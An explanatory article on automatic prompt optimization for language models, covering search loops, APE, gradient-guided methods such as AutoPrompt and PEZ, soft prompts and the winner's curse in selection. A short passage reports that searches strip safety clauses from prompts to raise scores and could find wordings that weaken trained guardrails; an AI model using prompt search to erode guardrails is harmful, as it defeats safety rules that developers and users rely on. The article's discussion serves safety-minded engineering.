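# Automated prompt search for large language models: how the methods work, and why their results are hard to control, read and deploy

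## What a prompt search does and what it returns

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. Two prompts with nearly the same meaning can lead the same model to quite different rates of correct answers. Most people look for good wording by trial and error. Prompt search, also called automatic prompt optimization or automatic prompt engineering, uses an algorithm that proposes prompts, scores each one on a set of examples and keeps the best. It does not change the model itself.

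### Prompts, tokens and embeddings

Prompts for repeated work usually come from a template with a blank in it. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Classify the tweet as positive or negative", followed by a slot for the tweet. The tweet changes with every use, and a prompt search tries to improve the fixed part of the template. The fixed part may include an instruction, which states the task, and demonstrations, which are example inputs and outputs for the model to imitate. In a commercial product, much of it is in the system prompt, which the developer writes and the model receives before the user's input. A system prompt can be pages long and include safety rules, descriptions of the software tools that the model may call, and a required output format.

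Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The model computes only with these numbers from then on, so one can adjust them directly instead of looking for better words. The resulting embeddings, which need not correspond to any word, are called a soft prompt. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes a soft prompt as a row of adjustable vectors $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$ in front of the embedded input. Soft prompts can work well, but people cannot read them. *Automatic Engineering of Long Prompts* (2023) points out that nobody can use them through an API either, the interface through which companies sell access to their models.

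The choice of method depends on how much access the developer has to the model. A developer with white-box access can read the model's parameters (the numbers that training fixed) and embeddings, and can compute derivatives, or gradients, from them. A developer with black-box access sends text and gets answers. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues, 2024) defines a black box strictly, as a model that reveals no parameters, gradients or token probabilities. Some methods need more than text answers but less than white-box access. They use the probability that the model gave to each possible next token. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that black-box models do not usually reveal these probabilities in full.

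### The formal problem

Let $P$ be the set of prompts that the search may return, $M$ the task model (the one that will do the work with the prompt), $x$ an input and $y$ the correct answer. A function $s$ compares the model's answer with $y$ and gives a number, in the simplest case 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The search is after

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in P} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\, s(M(p,x),\, y) \,\big].$$

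The expectation runs over all the inputs that the prompt might meet in use, which nobody has. In practice the search maximizes an average over $n$ examples with known answers, the validation set:

$$\hat{F}(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(M(p,x_i),\, y_i).$$

With 50 examples, one answer changes $\hat{F}$ by two percentage points. Schneider and colleagues add a noise term because a model can answer the same question differently on a second run.

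If $P$ contains every string of tokens, it is too large to enumerate. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, prompts of just twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the search has no list of the meaningful ones, and scoring one candidate takes $n$ rollouts, where a rollout is one run of the task model on one example.

The standard way to maximize a function of many variables is to compute its derivative and take a small step uphill. Words do not allow small steps, because nothing lies a thousandth of the way from "polite" to "courteous", so the derivative with respect to a word does not exist. Derivatives with respect to embeddings do exist, but a small step away from one token's embedding normally lands on numbers that belong to no token, and rounding back to a real word may undo the improvement. A score that can only be 0 or 1 is also a problem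 because it stays flat and then jumps, so gradient methods have to substitute something smoother, such as the probability of the right answer. A strict black box provides neither the derivatives nor the probabilities.

### The search loop

A prompt search looks for a good prompt without trying to prove that it is the best one. Ramnath and colleagues describe most methods in the field as a loop that starts with one or more seed prompts, scores them, proposes new candidates, keeps the promising ones, and repeats until the budget runs out or the scores stop improving.

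Suppose an online shop wants to sort customer messages into billing, delivery, technical fault and other. Someone writes a seed prompt that names the four categories and asks the model to pick one. Staff have already sorted 200 messages by hand. The shop uses 50 as a training set to find errors and 50 as a validation set to choose among candidate prompts, and it sets aside the other 100 as a test set.

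On the training messages, the seed prompt gets 36 of 50 right. Several of the errors are requests for refunds on lost parcels, which the task model labeled as delivery and the staff labeled as billing. A language model in a second role, the proposer model, receives the seed prompt with these errors and writes three candidates. One of them adds a rule to choose billing if the customer wants money back, even when the message mentions a parcel. On the validation set, the seed prompt gets 35 right and the candidates get 41, 37 and 33. The search keeps the candidate that got 41, collects its remaining errors on the training messages, and has the proposer model write three more candidates. The search stops after three rounds, having used 650 rollouts. The shop runs the winner on the test set only after the search ends, and only once, so that the selection process does not inflate the estimate of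 its accuracy.

The numbers here are invented, but the procedure is similar to the one in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), which split 100 to 300 examples equally between training and validation and allowed three rounds.

A prompt search usually returns one fixed prompt, which is then used for every later input, although Ramnath and colleagues also describe methods that choose a prompt for each query. The returned prompt may look nothing like the seed, the prompt the search started from. In one search in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), the seed was "You are a helpful assistant." The goal was a prompt that would make the model write text meeting exact constraints, such as word counts. The first rewrite the search accepted was a set of numbered rules under the warning "A programmatic checker will parse your output;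 any deviation scores 0." Over four accepted rewrites, the score on the examples used in the search rose by about 26 points, from 56.5% to 82.6%. On held-out examples, the gain was 9 points, from 67.5% with the seed to 76.5% with the final prompt.

### What guides the next proposal

The loop leaves open where new candidates come from, and this is the main difference between methods.

Gradient-guided search uses derivatives with respect to the embeddings to estimate which token changes would raise the score. It needs a white-box model, so it can't be used on models that developers can reach only through an API, according to *Concept Deep Dive*, a page in the AI company Mistral's documentation.

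The shop used something close to search guided by written criticism, in which a model looks at the failures, writes down what is wrong with the prompt, and rewrites it accordingly. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) called these criticisms "gradients" in natural language, and they are still known as textual gradients, although the method doesn't compute derivatives. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) disputes the comparison.

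An evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts. It makes new ones by altering a promising prompt (mutation) or combining parts of two (crossover), then uses their scores to choose which to keep. It does not need an explanation of why a prompt failed.

The remaining family of methods tries to save rollouts by using a surrogate model to predict how well untested candidates will do. The surrogate is a statistical model that takes little compute and is fitted to the scores so far. Schneider and colleagues turn each prompt into numbers, fit a model that predicts the prompt's error and how uncertain that prediction is, and then test the candidate with the largest expected improvement over the best one known. Their search picks from a finite pool of instructions and sets of demonstrations, whereas the shop's proposer model could write any prompt.

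The four families overlap. GEPA, a widely used method, combines written criticism with evolutionary selection. Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from the scores to write better candidates, fits none of the families neatly, and *p1* (2026) treats it as a separate line of work.

### From 2020 to 2026

Early methods used gradients, which AutoPrompt applied in 2020 to pick trigger words and several groups applied in 2021 to train soft prompts. Both approaches needed access to the model's internals, but many of the strongest models were available only through APIs, so researchers turned to methods that didn't need that access. In 2022, APE had a language model write candidate instructions from a few examples, and RLPrompt used reward signals to train a network that generates prompts.

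Several other methods appeared in 2023 alongside the first textual gradients. OPRO shows the proposer model earlier prompts with their scores, while Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt use evolutionary search. DSPy, from the same year, is a framework in which developers write a multi-step program and software works out the prompts. MIPROv2 added a surrogate model to DSPy in 2024, and GEPA followed in 2025. *ESPO* (September 2026) still credited GEPA with state-of-the-art results and listed several extensions that add memory of past errors or handle multiple objectives at once.

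Developers can now run a search without a research team. The *Prompt Optimization* documentation page for MLflow, an open-source AI platform, shows a GEPA search as a single function call, recommends 50 to 100 labelled examples, and has another language model grade the answers. Some 2026 research addresses what the task score leaves out. *CAPO* (2026) subtracts weighted penalties for broken rules from that score. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer lock chosen sections of the prompt so that the search cannot change them.

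### Three concerns

These last two methods address the worry that the person who starts a search has little control over which prompts it explores. The proposer model may rewrite any sentence, and the score alone determines what stays. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) reports that, on a task with two permitted labels, OPRO returned a prompt that had replaced them with "Positive" and "Negative", which were not valid answers. The shop could have had the same problem.

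That failure at least showed up as a low score. Violations of an unscored requirement, a rule in the prompt that the score does not measure, are harder to detect. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), three optimizers raised the share of exactly correct answers on a question-answering task from 19% to between 55% and 64%. The optimized prompts still contained the instruction to output only a JSON object (a machine-readable record), but the share of outputs that put reasoning before the object rose from 2.7% to between 26% and 62%. Outputs from the seed prompt often broke the rule too, but mostly by wrapping the object in formatting that a program can strip.

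People may also fail to understand the prompt a search returns. Sometimes they cannot even read it, as with the early trigger tokens that *Automatic Prompt Optimization with Prompt Distillation* (2025) describes as uninterpretable. Prompts in fluent English can also be puzzling. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) found that, with models of that period, automatic prompts nearly always equalled or beat hand-written ones, and that a reader who saw them before the scores might well have expected them to fail. If developers don't know which sentence makes a prompt effective, they can't easily tell which one is safe to change.

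The third worry is conflict with guardrails, the safety rules on a model's behaviour. A guardrail may sit in the prompt, in the model's training or in a separate filter. The prompt is the most exposed place, because a safety clause that slightly lowers accuracy counts as a defect under the score. Acharya and colleagues built a test of this kind, and searches without locked sections gave up the safety clauses to raise the score. Editing a prompt cannot remove guardrails that come from training, but a search that tries many wordings could still find one that weakens them. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* also raises the less obvious risk that guardrails do not protect a well-meaning user who trusts the output too much.

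### Free text and approved texts

All three concerns arise because $P$ can be any text. The developer can instead list approved texts for each position in the prompt, as *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) does. The number of possible prompts is then the product of the number of texts for each position, so three openings, four instructions and two output formats make 24 prompts. Reviewers can read every text before the search starts. The developer puts a safety clause in a position with only one approved text, so the search cannot drop it.

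Such a menu also lets researchers estimate what each text contributes. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) combined 15 common prompt components exactly three at a time, which gives 455 possible prompts. They tested sets of 21 prompts on 200 school arithmetic problems each, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Two techniques that earlier papers recommend, setting up equations and organizing the information in a table, clearly lowered accuracy. Helpful components were harder to find. The model already got about 83% right with no components, and the best combination the method picked added 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

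Acharya and colleagues note that approved wording does not guarantee approved behaviour. The model responds to the whole prompt, so a change in one section can alter how it treats another. With only a few hundred possible prompts, though, a developer can test every one. Testing all 455 of Xie and colleagues' prompts on 200 problems would take 91,000 rollouts. A menu's greater drawback is that it contains only what somebody thought to include. The shop's refund rule came from the errors, and a list written beforehand might well have missed it.

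## Setting up a search: examples, scores and a first method

The shop's refund rule came from 50 messages that staff had already sorted. A different 50 might have contained no refund requests, and the proposer model would have written about some other mistake. Before any search starts, someone has to choose the examples, the score, the seed prompt and the number of rollouts, and a good search method will not make up for bad choices.

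### Choosing and dividing the examples

The examples should resemble the inputs the prompt will be used on. *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) studied prompts for extracting facts from text and found that searches produced clearly worse prompts when their training and validation examples came from a different dataset. In one comparison, this lowered the score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

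Rare categories are easy to miss. If only two of the shop's training messages report a technical fault, the proposer model has very little information about that category. *Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (2025) avoided this by taking up to four training examples for each label and leaving the rest for the test set.

Some examples also do little to distinguish better prompts from worse ones. *p1* splits the variation in candidates' scores into random differences among answers to the same question and real differences among prompts. If a prompt gets a question right with probability $p$, and the model answers it $M$ times, the random part has variance $p(1-p)/M$, so more answers shrink it. But adding questions can shrink the real differences too, because a prompt that helps with one question may hurt with another, and the effects cancel in the average. A search on 30 competition mathematics problems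 made no progress, but a search on the two problems where candidates' scores differed most found a prompt that also helped on other reasoning benchmarks. Adding examples hurt the search less on a test of following exact instructions, where a good prompt tends to help with most questions.

Two questions may be enough to learn from, but they can't show how good the final prompt is. This is one reason to divide the examples into training, validation and test sets. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) suggests using 10–20% of the examples to develop prompts, 40–60% to choose among them and 20–30% for the final measurement. *VeRO* (2026), which has AI agents improve other agents, used 59 training, 60 validation and 486 test examples for one of its tasks. The search uses the training and validation sets repeatedly, so keeping them small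 saves money, but the test set needs to be large enough to give a stable score. Researchers with plenty of data can use larger validation sets. The searches in *RLPE* (2026) chose among candidate prompts using 490 to 678 questions, depending on the benchmark.

Reading some of the labels before starting a search helps to catch errors. When the model disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong, and the search can add a rule that reproduces the mistake.

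### Deciding what counts as a good answer

Exact match suits the shop because each message has one correct category. Even so, the comparison usually needs some tidying. For mathematics problems, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, had a program extract the final answer, convert it to standard notation and accept numbers within a millionth of the reference. For short written answers they also gave partial credit with a measure called F1:

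$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "city of Paris France", then $P$ is 1/4, $R$ is 1 and $F_1$ is 0.4. A search that maximizes $F_1$ will therefore favour prompts that keep answers short.

Accuracy can mislead when one category dominates. If 80% of the shop's messages were about delivery, a prompt that always answered "delivery" would score 80%. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and would give that prompt zero.

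Many tasks have no single right answer but have rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or valid JSON. The instruction-following test in *p1* gives a point only if the output satisfies every constraint. Code checks take little compute and always return the same result for the same output, but they cover only the requirements that someone has been able to program.

For qualities such as tone or the soundness of a research report, developers often use another language model as a judge. A judge may give different scores to the same text, and it may favour output from its own model family. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used such a judge on 24 tasks to choose its best candidate. It lists both problems among its limitations and suggests averaging several scores for each output to reduce the noise. Averaging does not correct favouritism, so it also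 makes sense to compare the judge's scores with people's scores on a sample of outputs.

People can do the scoring themselves. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes APOHF, a method that uses human preferences to pick the best prompt. The obstacle is the number of rollouts to score, which reached 650 even in the shop's small search.

A score can also combine several measures. Giummarra and colleagues report a weighted sum with 45% for quality, 20% for format, 20% for exact correctness and 15% for whether the request succeeded. On the mathematics problems, quality and correctness are both exact match, so getting the right answer carries 65% of the weight. A prompt that gained 5 points in correctness and lost 16 in format would still score very slightly higher. The weights determine which trade-offs the search can make, so a bad choice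 of weights can do real harm.

### The seed prompt and the budget

The seed can be a prompt already in use, a single line, or a prompt that a model wrote from examples. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (Ye, Axmed and colleagues, 2023) tried several kinds of seed, including a company's working prompt of more than 5,000 tokens.

A poor seed prompt makes a search look good. Giummarra and colleagues started from one-line prompts because, in a pilot, neither of their two optimizers could improve on a hand-tuned one. The hand-tuned prompt left too little headroom, meaning errors that a better prompt could remove. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, saw something similar when Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, rewrote its own instructions. With a one-sentence seed, nearly all of the eventual gain came from the first round of rewrites. When they restarted from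 a competent instruction on TREC, a question-classification task, only 5% of rewrites helped. A large gain over a one-line seed may therefore mean only that the seed was bad. Giummarra and colleagues also tested a prompt written by a person with ordinary care, which is a fairer comparison for anyone deciding whether a search is worth the money.

Most of the money spent on a search goes on scoring prompts. In *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026), searches with TextGrad, a tool that rewrites prompts using written criticism, took 24 steps. Each step used 5 training examples to find mistakes and 100 validation examples to check the rewritten prompt, for a total of 120 rollouts on training examples and 2,400 on validation examples.

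With a fixed budget, a larger validation set leaves room for fewer candidates. Hu and Tang gave GEPA 1,000 rollouts and either 16 or 256 validation examples. With 256, GEPA made only a tenth as many attempts at rewriting and found just three candidates. The final prompts gained about 19 points on fresh TREC questions with either set, so a noisy choice among many candidates seems to have worked about as well as a careful choice among few. MIPROv2 searches a set of instructions fixed in advance, so a larger validation set did not reduce its number of candidates. The larger set raised its gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points, but each evaluation took sixteen times as much computation.

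### Inferring an instruction from examples

A developer who has examples but no seed prompt can ask a model to guess the instruction. Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Instruction Induction* with a made-up scenario. Their prompt begins "I gave a friend an instruction and five inputs" and adds that the friend wrote an output for each one. It then lists the five input-output pairs and ends with "The instruction was", which the model completes. If the pairs are "cat → cats" and four others like it, a good completion is "write the plural of the word".

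They collected 24 tasks. Some involve single words, such as writing the first letter, forming the plural, giving an antonym, or translating into German, Spanish or French. Others include adding numbers, making a sentence formal, judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding which of two events caused the other.

Honovich and colleagues scored each induced instruction by giving it to a model without the five pairs, running it on 100 new inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. They required an exact match for some tasks, accepted a match in any order for lists, and measured word overlap for free text. Comparing the instruction itself with a human-written one would have taken less computation, but it would have ruled out odd wordings that still work. For example, a later search on the cause-and-effect task selected "write the sentence that comes first chronologically",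 which doesn't mention causes but got 84% right.

In 2022, instructions induced by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, scored 43.6% on this measure, while instructions written by humans scored 66.4%. The procedure used the instruction the model wrote without trying alternatives, so the obvious next step was to generate many instructions and keep the best.

### APE, a complete search in five steps

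Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, did exactly that with APE, short for Automatic Prompt Engineer.

1. The proposer model reads a few input-output pairs, usually in the "friend" prompt, and writes a pool of instructions, by default 50.
2. The task model runs every instruction on a small random subset of the training examples.
3. The search drops the instructions with low scores and tests the others on further examples, updating their averages. It repeats this until only a few remain.
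4. Optionally, the proposer model paraphrases the best instructions, and the new versions go through the same tests. Its prompt is "Generate a variation of the following instruction while keeping the semantic meaning."
5. The task model runs the finalists on all the training examples, and the search returns the one with the highest score.

Dropping weak candidates early greatly reduces the number of rollouts. Running 50 instructions on 100 examples each takes 5,000 rollouts. Running all 50 on 10 examples, the best 20 on another 20, and the best 5 on the remaining 70 takes 1,250. However, this can eliminate a good instruction that happens to score poorly on its first 10 examples.

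Zhou and colleagues tried two scores: the share of correct answers, and the probability that the task model assigned to the correct answer. They expected the probability to give a finer signal when most instructions were poor, but the share of correct answers agreed better with results on test examples. They also found that paraphrasing raised the average quality of the pool but usually left the top instruction unchanged, so they turned step 4 off by default. The paraphrase request contains only the instruction, not the examples that went wrong, so the new versions stay close to the old one without targeting its errors. Generating more instructions at the start was more useful. Test accuracy kept rising as the pool grew from 4 to 128 instructions, with smaller gains towards the end.

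With InstructGPT following the instructions, APE's instructions matched or beat the human ones on all 24 induction tasks. The average over the middle half of the results was 0.810 for APE's instructions and 0.749 for the human ones. The win on the rhyming task is questionable because the chosen instruction had the model capitalize the input, and the scorer accepted a word as its own rhyme. APE also matched or beat the human prompt on 17 of 21 harder tasks from a collection called BIG-Bench.

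These results are specific to the models of the time. APE had also found a longer version of the phrase "Let's think step by step" that raised accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 78.7% to 82.0%. Ye and colleagues retested both phrases on the next version of the model in 2023. The newer model scored much higher with either phrase, and the advantage of APE's version fell from 3.3 points to 1.0.

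### How much of the best score is luck

APE returns whichever instruction scored highest, as nearly every prompt search does, and this makes the winning score too high on average. Suppose twenty candidates would each get exactly 70% right in the long run, so that nothing separates them, and a search scores each one on 50 examples. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

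$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065,$$

or 6.5 percentage points. Some candidates will land above 70% and some below. If their errors are independent, the highest of twenty lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth:

$$0.70 + 1.87 \times 0.065 \approx 0.82.$$

The search reports 82% for a prompt that is no better than the other nineteen, an illusory gain that statisticians call the winner's curse. With 500 examples, the standard error falls to 2 points and the illusory gain to about 4. This gain is generally about $c_k\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score on a single example and $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal variables. The factor $c_k$ grows slowly, from 0.85 for three candidates to 1.87 for twenty. Giummarra and colleagues use the simpler approximation $\sqrt{2\ln k}$, which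 gives 2.45 for twenty candidates and so is better treated as a rough upper figure.

The shop's best candidate in its first round got 41 of 50 right, which is also 82%, but it was the best of only three candidates. If all three were no better than the seed, their best score would be about 38, and under the same assumptions one of them would reach 41 roughly one time in nine. By the end of the search, the shop had scored nine candidates on the same 50 messages, and luck alone could have added nearly 10 percentage points to the best score.

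This calculation's weak point is its assumption that the candidates' scores are independent. All the candidates are scored on the same examples, so an easy set raises every score together and does not help one candidate overtake another. The candidates are also rewrites of one another and often give identical answers. Suppose all twenty give the same answers on 40 of the 50 examples, getting 30 right, and each has an even chance of getting each of the other 10 right. They still average 35 right, but only those 10 examples can separate them. The best gets about 38, so selection adds about 6 percentage points instead of 12. In Hu and Tang's experiments, roughly half of the noise variance in a candidate's measured gain was specific to that candidate, and the candidates shared the rest. That cuts the effect of luck on the choice to about 70% of what the calculation gives for independent scores.

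Giummarra and colleagues estimated the gain that luck alone would produce in a search that had checked 20 candidates on 50 mathematics problems. They took the differences between the chosen candidate's results and the seed's, centred them on zero, flipped their signs at random and kept the best of 20 simulated candidates. Over 20,000 repetitions, the median gain from luck was 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points the search had reported.

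Real candidates do differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang's model gives the expected share as

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and $e$ that of the noise which is not common to them all. If the true accuracies vary by 2 points and the noise by 6.5, less than a tenth of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. With 500 examples the noise falls to 2 points and the share rises to about half. Small validation sets can also hide a difference altogether. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied at 16 of 24 right and then finished more than 8 points apart on 120 new examples.

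The test set therefore has to stay out of selection as well as feedback. A proposer model that reads the test questions and their answers as feedback can copy the answers into the prompt. Selection can also inflate the score, which is less obvious because the proposer model may never see the examples and the task model never changes. In the calculation above, picking the highest score was enough to turn 70% into 82%, and if those 50 examples had been the test set, the published result would have been 82%. *BT-APE* (2026) gives this as the reason for keeping its test examples, 40% of the data, out of the search entirely.

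Using the test set only at the end, to choose between finalists, also biases the result. Suppose a developer has two finalists, both truly 70% accurate, and picks the one that scores higher on 100 test examples. If the errors are independent, the higher score will be about 2.6 points too high on average. The shop avoids this bias by testing only its winner. The winner's score is still noisy, because with 100 examples the standard error for a 70% prompt is 4.6 points, which is more than many searches gain.

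## Search guided by gradients

APE has to run an instruction to find out how well it works. A developer with white-box access can estimate the effect of a change before trying it, because the computation that produces the model's answer can be differentiated. Unlike textual gradients, the resulting gradients are true derivatives.

### What the gradient measures

The usual loss is $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The loss is zero when the model is certain of the correct answer and grows as $p$ falls. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's embedding gives, for each number in the embedding, the rate at which the loss would change if only that number changed slightly. One backward pass, which works through the model's calculation in reverse, computes the gradients for every token in the prompt.

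To estimate what happens when a token with embedding $w$ replaces one with embedding $e$, the search multiplies each change in the embedding by the matching derivative and adds up the results:

$$\log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}} \;\approx\; (w - e) \cdot \nabla_e \log p.$$

This estimate is good for very small changes to a token's embedding, but the embedding of another token is usually some distance away. The formula extends the slope at the old token in a straight line, while the model's actual response may curve.

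Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and the gradient of $\log p$ at the current token were $(2, -1)$. The table shows three possible replacements. Its last column assumes that $\log p$ also has a second derivative of 1 with respect to the second number, which adds half the square of the change in that number.

| Replacement | Change in embedding | Estimated gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
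| A | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| B | (−0.2, 0.4) | −0.8 | −0.72 |
| C | (1.0, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.625 |

The estimate ranks A first, but C is better. C is also the longest jump, so its estimate can be the furthest off. If the curve bent downward by the same amount, C would lower $\log p$ by 0.625. The gradient is therefore useful for discarding bad replacements such as B, but the search still has to test the promising ones.

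### AutoPrompt

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, built a search on this division of labour. They used BERT and RoBERTa, early language models that fill in a missing word. To classify a film review, their template put the review first, then a few trigger tokens, then a blank. Certain words in the blank counted as "positive" and others as "negative", and the probability of a label was the total probability of its words. The search looked for trigger tokens that would work for every review:

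1. It fills each trigger slot with a placeholder.
2. It runs a batch of training examples and computes the gradient of the correct label's log-probability with respect to the embedding in one slot.
3. It takes the dot product of that gradient with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary and keeps the $k$ words with the highest values. Subtracting the current embedding first, as in the formula above, would lower every value equally and leave the order unchanged.
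4. It puts each shortlisted word into the slot, runs the model on a different batch, and keeps the prompt that gives the correct labels the highest probability.
5. It repeats the process and finally returns the prompt that did best on held-out development examples at any point.

Step 3 takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, regardless of vocabulary size, and step 4 adds $k$ forward passes. With a shortlist of 100, the search runs 100 tests per slot instead of tens of thousands. It was still slow on the hardware of the time. Trying different shortlist sizes, numbers of triggers and sets of label words for the film reviews took two days on eight graphics processors.

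On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, RoBERTa got 85.2% right with a hand-written template and 91.4% with the triggers. Retraining all of its parameters gave 96.7%. BERT's accuracy rose from 63.2% with the template to 82.3% with the triggers. Shin and colleagues wrote only one template by hand, so part of this 19-point gain may come from a template that suited BERT badly.

They also had BERT complete facts, such as where a person was born. It got 43.3% right with the triggers, against 31.1% with hand-written prompts and 34.1% with the best single prompts from an earlier method that mined and paraphrased text. The search could have raised the score by putting common answers into the prompt, so they barred proper nouns and all the answers in the training data from the trigger slots. Neither hand-written nor automatic prompts did much better than chance at judging whether two questions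 mean the same thing. When one label was much more common than the others, the search often found triggers that just made that label more likely.

### Soft prompts

Soft prompt tuning avoids the jump between words by giving up words. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a block of adjustable embeddings $P$ in front of the embedded input $X$ and repeatedly applied the update

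$$P \leftarrow P - \eta \, \nabla_P L([P; X],\, Y),$$

where $Y$ is the correct output and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The model's own parameters stay fixed. The steps can be as small as necessary, so the straight-line estimate stays reasonably accurate.

They tested this on T5, a family of Google models, using eight language-understanding tasks. Soft prompts worked as well as retraining the whole model for the largest version, which has 11 billion parameters, but less well for smaller ones. A five-token soft prompt for the largest model has only 20,480 adjustable numbers, and that model did well even with a single soft token. Soft prompts also seemed less likely to pick up quirks of the training data. After training on questions about Wikipedia, the soft prompt scored 66.8 on questions about textbooks, compared with 54.3 for the retrained model. The retrained model was slightly ahead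 on two of the six unfamiliar datasets. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) adds that the extra tokens increase the computation every time the model runs.

Lester and colleagues tried to read the prompts by looking up the real tokens nearest to each soft one. The neighbours often made sense as a group, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the sequence did not form an instruction. Replacing each soft token with its nearest real one loses the whole gain, according to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper suggests two reasons. Real tokens are sparse in the embedding space, so the nearest one is usually far away. The model was also trained only on real tokens, so its behaviour in the gaps between them may be very irregular.

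A newer approach trains a model to translate soft prompts into words. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained thousands of soft prompts on different tasks and taught a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to produce a description of the task from the soft prompt alone. One soft prompt sorted sentences by musical instrument, and the translator wrote "piano, violin, guitar, flute, drum, harp, cello, banjo". The first five were the actual categories. When used as prompts, the translations kept on average 32% of the soft prompts' performance. The translator was trained only to describe the task, not to capture anything else that made a soft prompt effective.

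### Searching with real tokens

The search can also stay on real tokens throughout. The simplest way is to project each embedding onto the nearest token's embedding after every gradient step, but a small step then has no effect, because the nearest token is still the one it started from.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, get around this with an algorithm called PEZ. It keeps a soft prompt $P$ in the background and computes the gradient at its projection $P'$:

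$$P' = \operatorname{Proj}(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma \, \nabla_{P'} L(P').$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size. After the last step, the search projects $P$ once more and returns real tokens. Suppose there are tokens at 0 and 1 on a line, the search starts at 0, and each gradient step moves 0.2 to the right. If the search moved to the nearest token after every step, it would return to 0 each time. PEZ instead lets the background value grow to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.6 the nearest token becomes 1, so PEZ computes the next gradient at 1. PEZ is an approximation too, because it computes the gradient at the nearest token but applies it to the background value.

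With GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, PEZ reached 88.1% accuracy on SST-2. The template alone gave 80.8%, projection after every step gave 87.6%, and a soft prompt gave 93.4%. On sorting news stories with two training examples per category, the template gave 58.3%, PEZ 70.1% and a soft prompt 74.9%. In both experiments, restricting the prompt to real tokens lowered accuracy by about five points compared with the soft prompt.

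PEZ did much worse in Patel and colleagues' test, which used a small T5 model and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It scored 38%, the same as no prompt, while the soft prompt scored 62%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the model answered every question "no" in one case and "yes" in the other. If so, the soft prompt also did little to help the model distinguish questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no".

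### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

PEZ moves through the space of embeddings. One can also give every word in the vocabulary an adjustable score for each slot and blend the words according to their scores. For scores $u_1, \dots, u_K$, *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (2025) gives the Gumbel-softmax formula for the weights:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((u_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big((u_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

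The model receives the blended embedding $\sum_i y_i E_i$, where $E_i$ is the embedding of word $i$ and $y_i$ is its weight. The $g_i$ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. They make the search try different words, and the chance that a word gets the largest weight depends on its score. The blend changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient steps can adjust the scores.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the blend is to a single word. If $u_i + g_i$ is 2, 1 and 0 for three words, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 0.25$, the first word has a weight of 0.98. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the weight of the word with the highest value approaches 1.

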